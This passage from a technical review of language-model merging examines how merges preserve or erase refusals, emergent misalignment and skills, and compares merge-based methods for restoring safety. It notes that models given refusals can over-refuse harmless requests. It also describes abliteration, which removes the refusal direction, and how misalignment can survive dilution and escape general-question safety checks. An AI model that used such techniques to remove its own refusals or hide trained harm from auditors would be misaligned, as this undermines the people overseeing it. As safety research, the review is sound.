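| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges refused nearly as many adversarial prompts as the refuser did, but grading accuracy fell from 77.0% to 12.9% or lower. TIES and DARE-TIES also inherited the refuser's over-refusal, rejecting about a quarter of harmless prompts.

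Random guessing among four grades would be right 25% of the time. The merges scored far below that, probably because they mostly gave no valid grade, which is probably also why the starting model scored 0.3%. A model that refuses gets no credit for grading, even if its hidden states still distinguish mild harm from severe harm. The merges clearly lost the tendency to answer with a grade, but they may have kept more of the ability to tell levels of harm apart than their scores suggest.

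The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011. In every block, the refuser's changes were four to five times as large as the grader's (0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35). Where the two conflicted, the sign elections chose the refuser's sign 73.5% of the time. This size difference is probably because the refuser was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000.

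The researchers therefore trained a new refuser on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. Grading should have recovered if size were the whole explanation, but accuracy stayed at 10.5% under linear merging and SLERP, and at 0.4% under TIES. It recovered only under DARE-TIES, where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0% and refusals fell from 85.3% to 29.2%.

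The rerun only partly supports the explanation based on vector size, and it changed more than size. The new refuser was weaker on its own, refusing 77.0% of adversarial prompts instead of 88.0%, so the fall in refusals after merging partly reflects a weaker parent. A cleaner test would rescale the original two vectors to equal length before merging, which the researchers leave to future work. They also tried only one mixing weight, and giving the grader a larger share might have preserved both behaviours. Results from one pair of objectives in a model with one billion weights can't show how common such collapses are.

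A search for the attention heads that each model relies on gives another reason to doubt a purely numerical account. Each attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. None of the merges could grade, even though they still relied on 49% to 65% of the head positions that the grader had relied on. The blended weights in those heads no longer performed the same function.

### How far size matters elsewhere

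Experiments on image models isolate the effect of task-vector length better. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on eight image-classification tasks and found that raising the learning rate tenfold made the task vectors five to seven times as long. When only one of the eight models had such a long vector, average accuracy after merging fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES.

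Their remedy is to shrink the long vector to the average length of the others, then briefly train the shrunken model to reproduce the original's outputs on unlabelled images. After that, task arithmetic scored 70.0% and TIES 73.1%. They advise shrinking the longer vector rather than stretching the shorter one, because their models tolerated smaller changes well but fell below the untuned model's accuracy when they tripled the changes. *Task Alignment* (2026), another study of image models, uses a simpler baseline called NormAvg, which rescales every task vector to the length of the shortest and then averages them.

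Yoshida and colleagues also found that parents merged badly when their training had lowered their confidence, a cause unrelated to length. Task arithmetic on these parents scored only 51.0%. The researchers recommend merging overconfident parents and correcting the confidence afterwards, for example by temperature scaling.

A large difference in size between task vectors is sometimes harmless in language models, but it may have hurt a merge of two Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tunes in *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The task vector from supervised training was about 30 times as long as the one from reinforcement learning. The two parents averaged 44.1% and 45.5% on six mathematics tests, while their TIES merge averaged 37.8%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the supervised vector dominated the sign election.

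Their other results suggest that the trimming step was the problem. When they instead kept the largest 30% of changes and scaled them up to restore the vector's original length, TIES reached 48.4%, although the sign election was as lopsided as before. Adding the two trimmed and rescaled vectors at full strength, with no election, gave 47.8%. Without trimming, the sum scored 0.9 points less, still better than both parents. The reinforcement-learning vector evidently improved the merge despite being a thirtieth as long as the other vector. A size gap is therefore a warning sign, but the damage depends on the merging method and on how well the skill of the parent with the shorter vector tolerates disturbance.

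### Behaviours that both parents share

The idea that merging keeps shared behaviour and erases the rest goes back at least to Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*. They trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. In part of the training data, they inserted special tokens that revealed the answer through a rule, such as which of two tokens came first. Each copy learned both the real task and its own shortcut.

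When Zaman and colleagues averaged the weights of two copies of a model with different shortcuts, the merged model still judged reviews well but lost both shortcuts. When the copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the shared shortcut survived with a small drop in accuracy. An average of six copies, each with a different shortcut, lost almost all of them. The researchers also found that shared knowledge tended to depend on similar weights in each copy, while unshared knowledge tended to depend on different weights.

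Merging can usefully remove a shortcut that only one parent learned, but a fault that both parents share may survive. Zhou and Rodolà (September 2026) tested this in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* using emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, they used one public adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice. Both adapters make the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

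They merged the medical adapter with either the financial adapter or a benign one trained for an unrelated task. A language model judged the answers, and only coherent answers counted. In the table, λ is the second adapter's share. When both parents are misaligned, 100% is the rate predicted by interpolating between their own rates, and when the partner is benign, it is the medical adapter's original rate.

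| Model and second adapter | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned models preserved 83% to 96% of their broad misalignment at every mixing weight. Merging a misaligned model with a benign one in equal parts left about 1%. A difference in norm between the adapters cannot explain this loss, because Zhou and Rodolà rescaled each module of the benign adapter to match the norm of the same module in the medical adapter.

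The misaligned parent models had learned from different data, so it isn't obvious why their changes should reinforce each other. Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026) offer a partial answer in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. In each model, they ranked the attention heads by how strongly they moved the hidden state in a direction associated with misaligned answers. The same three heads were in the top five for all three models.

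Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. They also moved the output of the three common heads from one misaligned model to another, which on average restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for a harmful answer. These figures come from nine prompts, and none of the models was a merge. Still, if fine-tuning on different harmful data changes the same heads in compatible ways, averaging the models' weights should preserve the effect.

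Models that share a skill do not always merge well. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of mathematics models that different groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Two 7-billion-weight models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on the MATH competition problems, but their linear merge scored 63.0%, below the starting model's 71.5%. By contrast, two models trained on worked examples scored 71.5% and 45.5%, and their merge scored 71.9%.

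Wu, Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the parents' updates, which were sparse and nearly at right angles, as if each model had learned a different way to reach the same answers. The angles can't fully explain the failures, because the updates of the public fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues averaged successfully were also nearly at right angles. Some of the figures also look doubtful, because two different pairs of smaller models have identical linear-merge scores on both tests, to two decimal places. The study is therefore a reason to test a merge even when both parents are good at the same thing, but it is weak evidence about why such merges fail.

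### Broad misalignment fades before the trained harm

A merge can weaken both the harmful behaviour that developers trained directly into the misaligned adapters, such as giving bad medical advice, and the broad misalignment that came with it. Zhou and Rodolà measured both with matching sets of eight questions. In the general set, for instance, a user asks for a way to make a quick buck, and in the medical set a doctor asks the same question.

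As the benign share grew, the broad misalignment disappeared before the trained harm did. At λ = 0.4, the merge with the medical adapter on Qwen retained 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the trained harm. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, merging preserved the trained harm significantly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Merging the Llama adapters with two other benign partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, gave the same order.

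This makes a common safety check misleading. Someone who merges a suspicious adapter with a benign one to dilute it, then tests the result with general questions, may find almost nothing wrong. Yet the merged model could still give harmful answers to patients' questions more than a third as often as before the merge. The check has to include questions from the domain the adapter was trained on, which the uploader may not disclose.

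The gap between the two behaviours varied. When a random adapter made up a quarter of the mix, the medical adapter on Qwen retained 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its trained harm, while the financial adapter retained 87% and 88%. At ordinary scale, without matched lengths, a benign adapter trained on retrieval removed both behaviours when it made up only 10% of the mix, so a strongly aligned partner can remove the trained harm too.

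Zhou and Rodolà argue that the trained behaviour survives better than the broad one because of redundancy, meaning it has more backups among the adapter's changes. As evidence, they kept random subsets of an adapter's changes, without a second adapter, and the trained behaviour again survived better. But if the remaining changes kept their original size, as the description suggests, keeping a random half also halves the adapter's average effect. The test may therefore have again measured the effect of weakening the adapter rather than redundancy.

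A difference in starting strength could produce the same order. Suppose each answer is a single choice between a harmful and a harmless option, and the harmful option's logit is 5 below the other's before fine-tuning. The adapter raises it to 3 above on medical questions but only to 1 below on general ones. When the adapter is reduced to 60% of its strength, the probability of harm falls from 95% to 45% on medical questions (47% of its full-strength value) and from 27% to 7% on general ones (26%). In this example, the broad behaviour fades faster only because it started weaker. Zhou and Rodolà found the same order with several cut-offs for what counts as misaligned, but that does not rule out this explanation.

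The merging method affected how fast both behaviours faded. At λ = 0.2 on Qwen, linear merging retained 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the trained harm, while TIES retained 26% and 50%. But when Kozodoi and colleagues merged five experts, TIES preserved refusals better than averaging did, so it does not consistently protect or erase behaviours.

All these merges combined adapters on a frozen model, so the output head, embeddings and normalisation layers never changed. Merges of complete models might behave differently. The scoring looks reasonably sound, because a second model agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.79, and one human annotator agreed at 0.80 on 62 answers.

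### An ability that neither parent had

Merging can also fail to create an ability that joint training does create. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One parent oracle had learned to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about the instructions given to the observed model. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together.

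The oracles were tested on a form of auditing that was not in their training, which was to find a secret word that the observed model had learned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle found 23.7% of the words, while neither single-task parent found more than 9.5%. Merges of the two parents, including TIES merges, found between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge achieved 84% of the joint oracle's above-chance score on classification, but only 53% of its score on auditing.

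A weighted merge can only add up multiples of the parents' task vectors. Zhou and Rodolà therefore looked for the multiples α and β that bring the sum closest to the joint oracle's task vector J:

minimise |J − αA − βB|²

where A and B are here the parents' task vectors. For Qwen3-8B, the best sum accounted for 37% of J's squared length, and for Gemma-2-9B, 30%. Separate multiples for each module raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The remainder was useless by itself and found none of the secret words. But as Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the best sum on Qwen3-8B, the auditing score rose almost in a straight line from 9.7% to 23.7%.

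The low percentages alone do not prove that merging cannot produce the ability. Two training runs can produce similar skills with quite different weights, so a merge might in principle audit well without resembling this joint oracle. The direct test is stronger evidence, because every merge that Zhou and Rodolà tried found at most slightly more than half as many words as the joint oracle.

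## Merging as a way to restore safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. The model fulfilled 3% of harmful requests before this training and 87% after it. The second figure probably overstates the danger, because the scoring counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. GPT-4 rated the same answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.06 to 2.25. Llama 3's compliance rose by only about three percentage points at a normal learning rate.

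The safety-trained weights still exist in the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, so a merge can restore some of them without repeating the safety training. The repairs below are ordered from least to most selective. In the formulas, P is the pretrained model, S is the safety-trained model made from it, F is the fine-tuned model that needs repair, and λ is F's share of the merge.

### Averaging with a safer model

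The simplest repair averages the model from before fine-tuning with the one after it:

M = (1 − λ)S + λF

Farn, Su and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024). They trained adapters for four harmless tasks and chose λ by task performance on held-out data, without any safety data. Harmful compliance in the table is the share of requests a model fulfilled from HEx-PHI, a fixed list of 330 harmful requests. The original model fulfilled 1.2% of them.

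| Task | Score before tuning | After tuning | Merged | Compliance after tuning | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Programming | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The merges kept all the improvement on the tasks and removed much of the harm. The squared-distance rule helps explain this result. At λ = 0.5, the loss on refusals rises by only a quarter as much as it does at λ = 1, and the loss on the new task rises by only a quarter as much as it does at λ = 0. Farn and colleagues found the best balance at a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6.

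The medical score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, not whether the advice is correct, so the result is less impressive than it looks. On the same task, models merged with SLERP and DARE still fulfilled 24% and 23% of harmful requests. The SLERP figure is odd because SLERP and linear merging give almost identical weights when the parents are this close. A different λ or the implementation may explain the figure.

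The safer parent can be a model other than the original. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to understand images, after filtering unsafe text and pictures out of the data. The model still complied with 54% of harmful text requests, up from 10%, and with 96% of harmful requests that involved images.

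Further training on safety examples brought both rates below 1%, but the model then refused 73% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, up from 20%. Its average accuracy on three image benchmarks also fell from 64% to 42%, mostly because accuracy collapsed on one of them.

Lee and colleagues then merged this safety-tuned model with a copy trained on conversations about images, weighting them 40% and 60%. The merged model complied with about 0.5% of harmful requests and scored 61.7% on image accuracy, close to the conversation-trained copy's 64.4%. They chose the ratio using a score that combines accuracy and harmful compliance but leaves out over-refusal, so a good score doesn't rule out that the merged model still refuses harmless questions, as the safety-tuned model did.

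### Adding and subtracting whole task vectors

RESTA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in 2024, works by subtraction. Its user fine-tunes a copy of the safety-trained model on harmful answers to get a harmful model U, then subtracts the resulting task vector from the model that needs repair:

M = F − α(U − S)

α sets how much to subtract. The method assumes that the unwanted change in F points in roughly the same direction as U − S. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested their own version because the original harmful data were no longer available. With α = 0.5, the best value they found, this version often reduced harmful compliance but also removed much of what the model had learned. The comparison in the next part gives the figures.

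MergeAlign adds a vector instead. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, used it on specialist models that developers had trained directly from a pretrained model, so they had never learned to refuse. If D is such a specialist, the merge is

M = P + (D − P) + (S − P) = D + (S − P)

This is task arithmetic with both vectors at full strength. Thakkar and colleagues applied it to a medical and a financial specialist based on Llama 3 8B, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as S. In the table, the subject scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the safety scores are the share of safe answers to a fixed set of 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful output.

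| Model | Medicine | Safe answers | Finance | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
| Specialist after preference training | 59.8 | 45.8% | 74.1 | 49.6% |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 92.3% | 73.2 | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

MergeAlign was nearly as safe as the instruction-tuned model, and its average score in each subject fell by less than half a point. Some individual test scores changed more. In finance, accuracy on questions about company reports fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, while the score for judging the tone of financial news rose from 65.6% to 74.3%.

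Preference training did much worse than MergeAlign, but the comparison was weak because the preference training used adapters and only 7,000 examples. On BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts, training all the medical model's weights raised its share of safe answers from 81.5% to 89.6%, while MergeAlign reached 99.7%.

When Thakkar and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, both safety and mathematical skill deteriorated. The same procedure made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B safer with little effect on its programming. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. Weight drift alone does not explain the difference well, because the code model had also moved very far from its starting model, by 87% in Harmon and colleagues' measurements.

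### Repairing selected layers or weights

Adding or averaging whole models changes every layer, including those where fine-tuning did no harm to safety. Safe LoRA tries to repair only the layers that need it. It assumes that the change from pretrained to safety-trained weights shows which directions matter for safety, and it processes each matrix that has an adapter as follows:

1. Calculate V = S − P for that matrix, and from it C = VVᵀ / |V|, where |V| is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
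2. Multiply the adapter's change ΔW by C, which keeps mainly the parts of ΔW that lie along strong directions of V.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If it is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the matrix alone.

The procedure needs only the pretrained and safety-trained checkpoints, which developers often publish together, and requires no data or training. On the Alpaca model described above, it cut harmful compliance from 87% to 7%. In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Repairing about 11% of the adapted matrices reduced harmful compliance from 45% to 9%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8.

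The geometry does not fully support Hsu and colleagues' explanation that a low similarity marks a change that has moved away from alignment. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW, so the cosine between them stays the same. A change that exactly undid the safety training would therefore get the same score as one that doubled it, and Safe LoRA might leave it in place. Multiplying by C also changes the size of the update, so some of the benefit may come simply from shrinking the fine-tuning in the selected matrices.

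SafeMERGE uses the same similarity test but repairs the selected matrices differently. Djuhera and colleagues first train a separate safety adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Where the cosine is below τ, they blend the two adapters:

ΔW_merged = λΔW_F + (1 − λ)ΔW_safe

The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75. The best λ was between 0.6 and 0.9, so the safety adapter made up less than half of each blend. The method altered 28 or 29 matrices in the Llama models and 34 in the Qwen models, but altering as few as eight was enough to reduce harm substantially.

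The table compares the repairs after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The harmful-compliance rates are for DirectHarm, a fixed list of harmful requests.

| Model or repair | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
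| Merge with the original model | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| Safety examples added to training | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept all the mathematical skill and made both models safer than they were before fine-tuning. This safety gain is possible because the safety adapter adds refusals that the original models lacked. The fairest comparison is with the row above it, which uses the same collection of safety examples. SafeMERGE's advantage over that row is only two to four percentage points, although SafeMERGE can reuse one safety adapter for many fine-tuned models.

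RESTA erased almost everything that Qwen had learned about these problems, and merging with the original model erased about half of it. The merging result may not be a fair test of Farn and colleagues' method, because Djuhera and colleagues' formula adds half of each original weight to the fine-tuned weight instead of averaging the two.

LED-Merging selects individual weights instead of whole matrices. It addresses a different situation, in which the safety-trained model is one of several parents that a developer adds to a pretrained model. Ma, Liu and colleagues estimate the importance of each weight for a task by

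importance = average of |weight × gradient of the loss|

over example questions and answers. For each parent, they keep only the weights that rank near the top in both that parent and the pretrained model. They then discard every weight that more than one parent's list contains. The merge adds each parent's changes only at its remaining weights, so no two parents change the same one.

The merge of a Mistral chat model and a mathematics model fulfilled 16% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, far fewer than either parent model. However, it scored 50.3% on GSM8K, almost the same as the chat parent's 50.2% and well below the mathematics parent's 75.4%.

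Leaving out the step that discards shared weights raised the GSM8K score to 72.9% and harmful compliance to 63.0%, so that step produces most of the safety and most of the loss in mathematics. This is probably because many of the weights that matter for one also matter for the other. The loss in mathematics was even larger for Llama 3 8B. The chat and mathematics parents scored 81.1% and 79.0% on GSM8K, but their merge scored 49.9%. The merge's harmful compliance was 21.0%, almost the same as the chat model's 21.5%, so the developer would have done better to keep the chat model.

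### Removing a harmful direction from the donor

SubSafe-Merge, the repair that Ma, Shi and colleagues proposed alongside SkillSafe-Bench, filters a donor's task vector before the merge. It starts from a public "abliterated" copy of the safety-trained model, meaning one whose maker has edited the weights to remove the direction in the hidden state that triggers refusal. For each matrix, the difference between the original and this copy yields a few main directions, the columns of Q. SubSafe-Merge removes whatever part of donor B's change lies along them:

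M = S + λ(I − QQᵀ)(B − S)

The overlap is the share of the donor's change, measured by squared length, that this step removes:

overlap = |QQᵀ(B − S)|² / |B − S|²

For example, let the safety direction be (1, 0) and the donor's change (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 0.36, and the projection leaves (0, 0.8). Safe LoRA keeps the part of a change that lies along its safety directions, whereas SubSafe-Merge deletes that part. Both methods can work because they estimate the directions from different pairs of models, and because a change along a safety direction can strengthen or weaken refusal.

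The directions do matter for refusal. When Ma, Shi and colleagues removed just one direction per matrix from Qwen2.5-7B's own weights, harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K score fell only from 80% to 79%. They then merged various donors into Qwen at λ = 0.6, with and without the projection:

| Donor | Overlap | Compliance, plain merge | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
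| Abliterated by the same recipe | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Abliterated by another recipe | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 0.03 | 28% | 29% |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The first donor was the successful one. The projection returned Qwen to about its original level of safety, and its GSM8K score stayed at 80%. It did the same for Llama 3.1 8B, where compliance fell from 31% to 18% and the GSM8K score rose from 69% to 71%.

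This success is limited because, with an overlap of 0.99, the projection deletes nearly the entire donor and leaves almost the original model. The merged model's mathematics score should then stay the same, since the donor brought no new skill that the projection could damage. A more useful case would be a donor that is good at something but has also lost its refusals. Fine-tunes for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law had overlaps of only about 0.001, so the projection would probably preserve such skills.

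The last donor in the table shows the main weakness. Its makers trained it to comply, and it fulfilled 63% of harmful requests on its own, but its change was almost at right angles to the safety directions, so the projection had almost nothing to remove. In a matrix with thousands of dimensions, a random change would also have an overlap far below 1% with a handful of directions. A low overlap means only that the donor's change is unrelated to one known way of removing refusal, and there are evidently others. Across six public copies of Qwen described as uncensored or abliterated, overlap poorly predicted how many harmful requests each one fulfilled.

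Projection was limited in a different way on Mistral 7B. It lowered compliance on fixed prompts from 59% to 48%, the same as before the merge, but under SkillSafe-Bench's automated search it lowered compliance only from 68% to 66%. Projection can only remove changes that the donor introduced, so it cannot add resistance that the original model lacked. The original Mistral already fulfilled 50% of requests under this search, and the repaired model fulfilled only eight more out of 50, a difference that may be noise.

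The search gave better results for the other two models. Projection lowered compliance from 54% to 36% for Qwen and from 34% to 16% for Llama. However, Qwen's apparent improvement disappeared when Ma, Shi and colleagues used their set of reworded requests. The repaired merge fulfilled 76% of those requests, the same as the original model, and the plain merge fulfilled 72%.

They also tried deleting the donor's entire change from each matrix where the overlap was high. This gave 17% on fixed prompts and 74% on rewordings, about the same as the projection. They call this variant SafeMERGE, but it lacks the blend with a safety adapter, so the comparison does not show how Djuhera and colleagues' full method would perform under adaptive tests.

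### Requirements, costs and tests

The accuracy losses in this table are relative to the fine-tuned model or, for merges of several parents, the best parent on the task.

| Repair | What it needs | Loss in task accuracy | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of before and after | The original model | None on four tasks | Fixed prompts |
| Vision-language merge | A safety-tuned copy | About 3 points | Fixed prompts |
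| RESTA, as replicated | Harmful data and training | Up to 21 points | Fixed prompts |
| MergeAlign | Pretrained and safety-trained models | Under 0.5 points in medicine and finance, more in mathematics | Fixed prompts |
| Safe LoRA | The same two models and a threshold | Up to 4 points | Fixed prompts |
| SafeMERGE | The same, plus safety data and training | Under 1 point | Fixed prompts |
| LED-Merging | Example data, gradients and a search for settings | 18 to 31 points on GSM8K | Fixed prompts |
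| SubSafe-Merge | An abliterated copy of the original | None, but the donors added no skill | Fixed and adaptive |

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning is a sensible first attempt, since anyone who fine-tuned the model already has both checkpoints. It suits cases where the original model reliably refuses harmful requests and the fine-tuning was light. Of the more selective methods, SafeMERGE has the best published results, but it requires training a safety adapter. Like training the adapter, Hammoud and colleagues' search for safer mixing weights needs safety data, but the search has to be repeated for every new merge.

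Of the repairs discussed here, only SubSafe-Merge has results from adaptive attacks, and they are mixed. The other repairs could share Qwen's weakness to reworded prompts despite their low rates. Djuhera and colleagues deliberately left out such tests, saying they were studying damage from harmless fine-tuning, not attacks.

Over-refusal is the least examined drawback of restoring safety by merging. Benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a repaired model can keep its scores while refusing legitimate requests. Thakkar and colleagues give an example of a successful repair that comes close to over-refusal. Asked how to make a walkway slippery, the original specialist model listed methods, while the merged model replied that doing so is generally inadvisable because people might fall. That answer is safer if a prankster is asking, but it doesn't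 help someone building a test track for shoes.

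## Replacing attention, feed-forward or whole layers

The repairs in the previous section blend two models' weights or filter the differences between them. A transplanted matrix is copied without blending, so it must process hidden states from layers it wasn't trained with, and the layers after it must use its output.

### Why a transplant is harsher than an average

Suppose that an attention part consists of just two numbers: V multiplies the input, and O multiplies the result.

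| Model | V | O | Output for input x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1 | 1 | x |
| Parent B | 2 | 0.5 | x |
| Average of A and B | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125x |
| A with B's O | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5x |
| A with B's V | 2 | 1 | 2x |

The two parent models produce identical outputs, but their attention value (V) and output (O) matrices are scaled differently. Averaging the parents' weights gives an error of 12.5%, while copying only V or only O from one parent to the other halves or doubles the output. Copying both matrices together would cause no error.

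Real transplants often do less harm than this. Each block only adds its result to the hidden state, so much of what later layers receive comes from unchanged parts. Corresponding parts of fine-tuned copies of one model also have similar functions, and a transplant leaves most matrices unchanged instead of altering all of them as averaging does.

Replacing a single attention head can change a model's behaviour. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), researchers took an early checkpoint that did worse than chance on a test and gave it one head from a mature checkpoint of the same model. Even though the head received the early checkpoint's hidden states, it closed 35% of the gap between the two checkpoints in a model with 160 million weights, 68% in one with 410 million and 41% in one with 1 billion.

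### Procedure and controls

A careful transplant experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a source and a target with the same architecture, preferably two versions of one starting model.
2. Match their matrices, after converting both models' matrix names to a common form, as Yoon and colleagues do.
3. Copy the chosen matrices and their bias terms. Record which model supplied the embeddings, normalisation layers and output head.
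4. Copy the target's own matrices into itself as a check on the code. Its logits should not change.
5. Test the new model and both unmodified models on the same questions, with the same prompts, length limit and grading.
6. Repeat the transplant with equally large parts from elsewhere in the source.

Both unmodified models need to be tested for comparison. The target's score is the baseline for measuring what the transplant changed, and the source's score shows how much there was to transfer. If the source also does badly, the prompt or the grading may be at fault.

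The last step can reveal that the chosen part isn't special. In a related experiment, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped attention patterns, rather than weights, between two checkpoints. In one model, the chosen middle layers transferred about 0.72 of the behaviour under study, but two random sets of layers transferred 0.63 to 0.74. Both random sets contained the same important layer, which the researchers then tested separately.

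### Copying the output projection

To look for the part of a transformer that makes it reason, Shao and Wu copied weights into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the Qwen model. They copied one group of matrices at a time, in every block, and tested each resulting model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Model | Score | Problems solved | Tokens per answer |
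|---|---|---|---|
| Target, unmodified | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output projection (O) copied | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Q, K and V copied | 0 | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLPs copied | 0 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Source, unmodified | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

With the source model's output projections, the target model solved almost as many problems as the source and used less than half as many tokens. With the source's Q, K and V matrices, it still wrote relevant sentences but reasoned badly. With the source's MLPs, it wrote nonsense, repeating a few words over and over.

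The gain is only four problems, and Shao and Wu give no error bars. Even if the transplant added four correct answers and lost none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, according to the calculation used earlier for SkillSafe-Bench.

Other tests show how much the same two models' scores vary with the random seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran each model with ten seeds. The target averaged 11.3%, or 3.4 problems, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. The source averaged 28.7%, or 8.6 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the source's score ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% depending on the seed.

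Changing the prompt template can produce as large a gain as the transplant did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the unmodified target with several templates. It solved none of the 30 problems with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work, six with Qwen's own template and five with no template.

Shao and Wu had a similar problem. Their recombined models often wrote nonsense through the software's chat interface, so Shao and Wu used its plain text-generation interface, where the answers were coherent. The new output projections may have mainly changed how the model responds to a prompt, or made it write longer answers, without adding much ability to reason.

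At 7 billion weights, copying the output projections still made answers longer and did not reduce accuracy, but it no longer notably improved results on hard problems. Shao and Wu blame the normalisation layers, whose learned weights differ more between the two larger models. When they copied those layers too, the model still failed to reason. They suggest that the target's remaining matrices did not fit the new normalisation layers. They may be right, but this test does not support their explanation, which would fit failure with or without the new layers. The gain in the smaller model may also have been partly due to chance.

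One of Shao and Wu's two other arguments for the output projection is that fine-tuning changed it at least twice as much as any other kind of matrix in the 14- and 32-billion-weight models. But in the 1.5-billion-weight model, where the transplant worked, it changed only the second most.

Shao and Wu's other argument comes from training. They fine-tuned the output projections of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct along with its embeddings, output head and normalisation layers, and froze the rest. The model went from 5 to 11 correct AIME problems, the same as when they trained every weight. (A later section covers their version without the output projections.) Training these parts is therefore one way to teach reasoning, but it may not be the only way, because they did not try training the MLPs alone.

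In the transplants on one small model, copying the output projections did no visible harm and may have helped, while copying the other parts caused serious damage. This is too little evidence to show that reasoning resides in the output projection.

### Destroying modules

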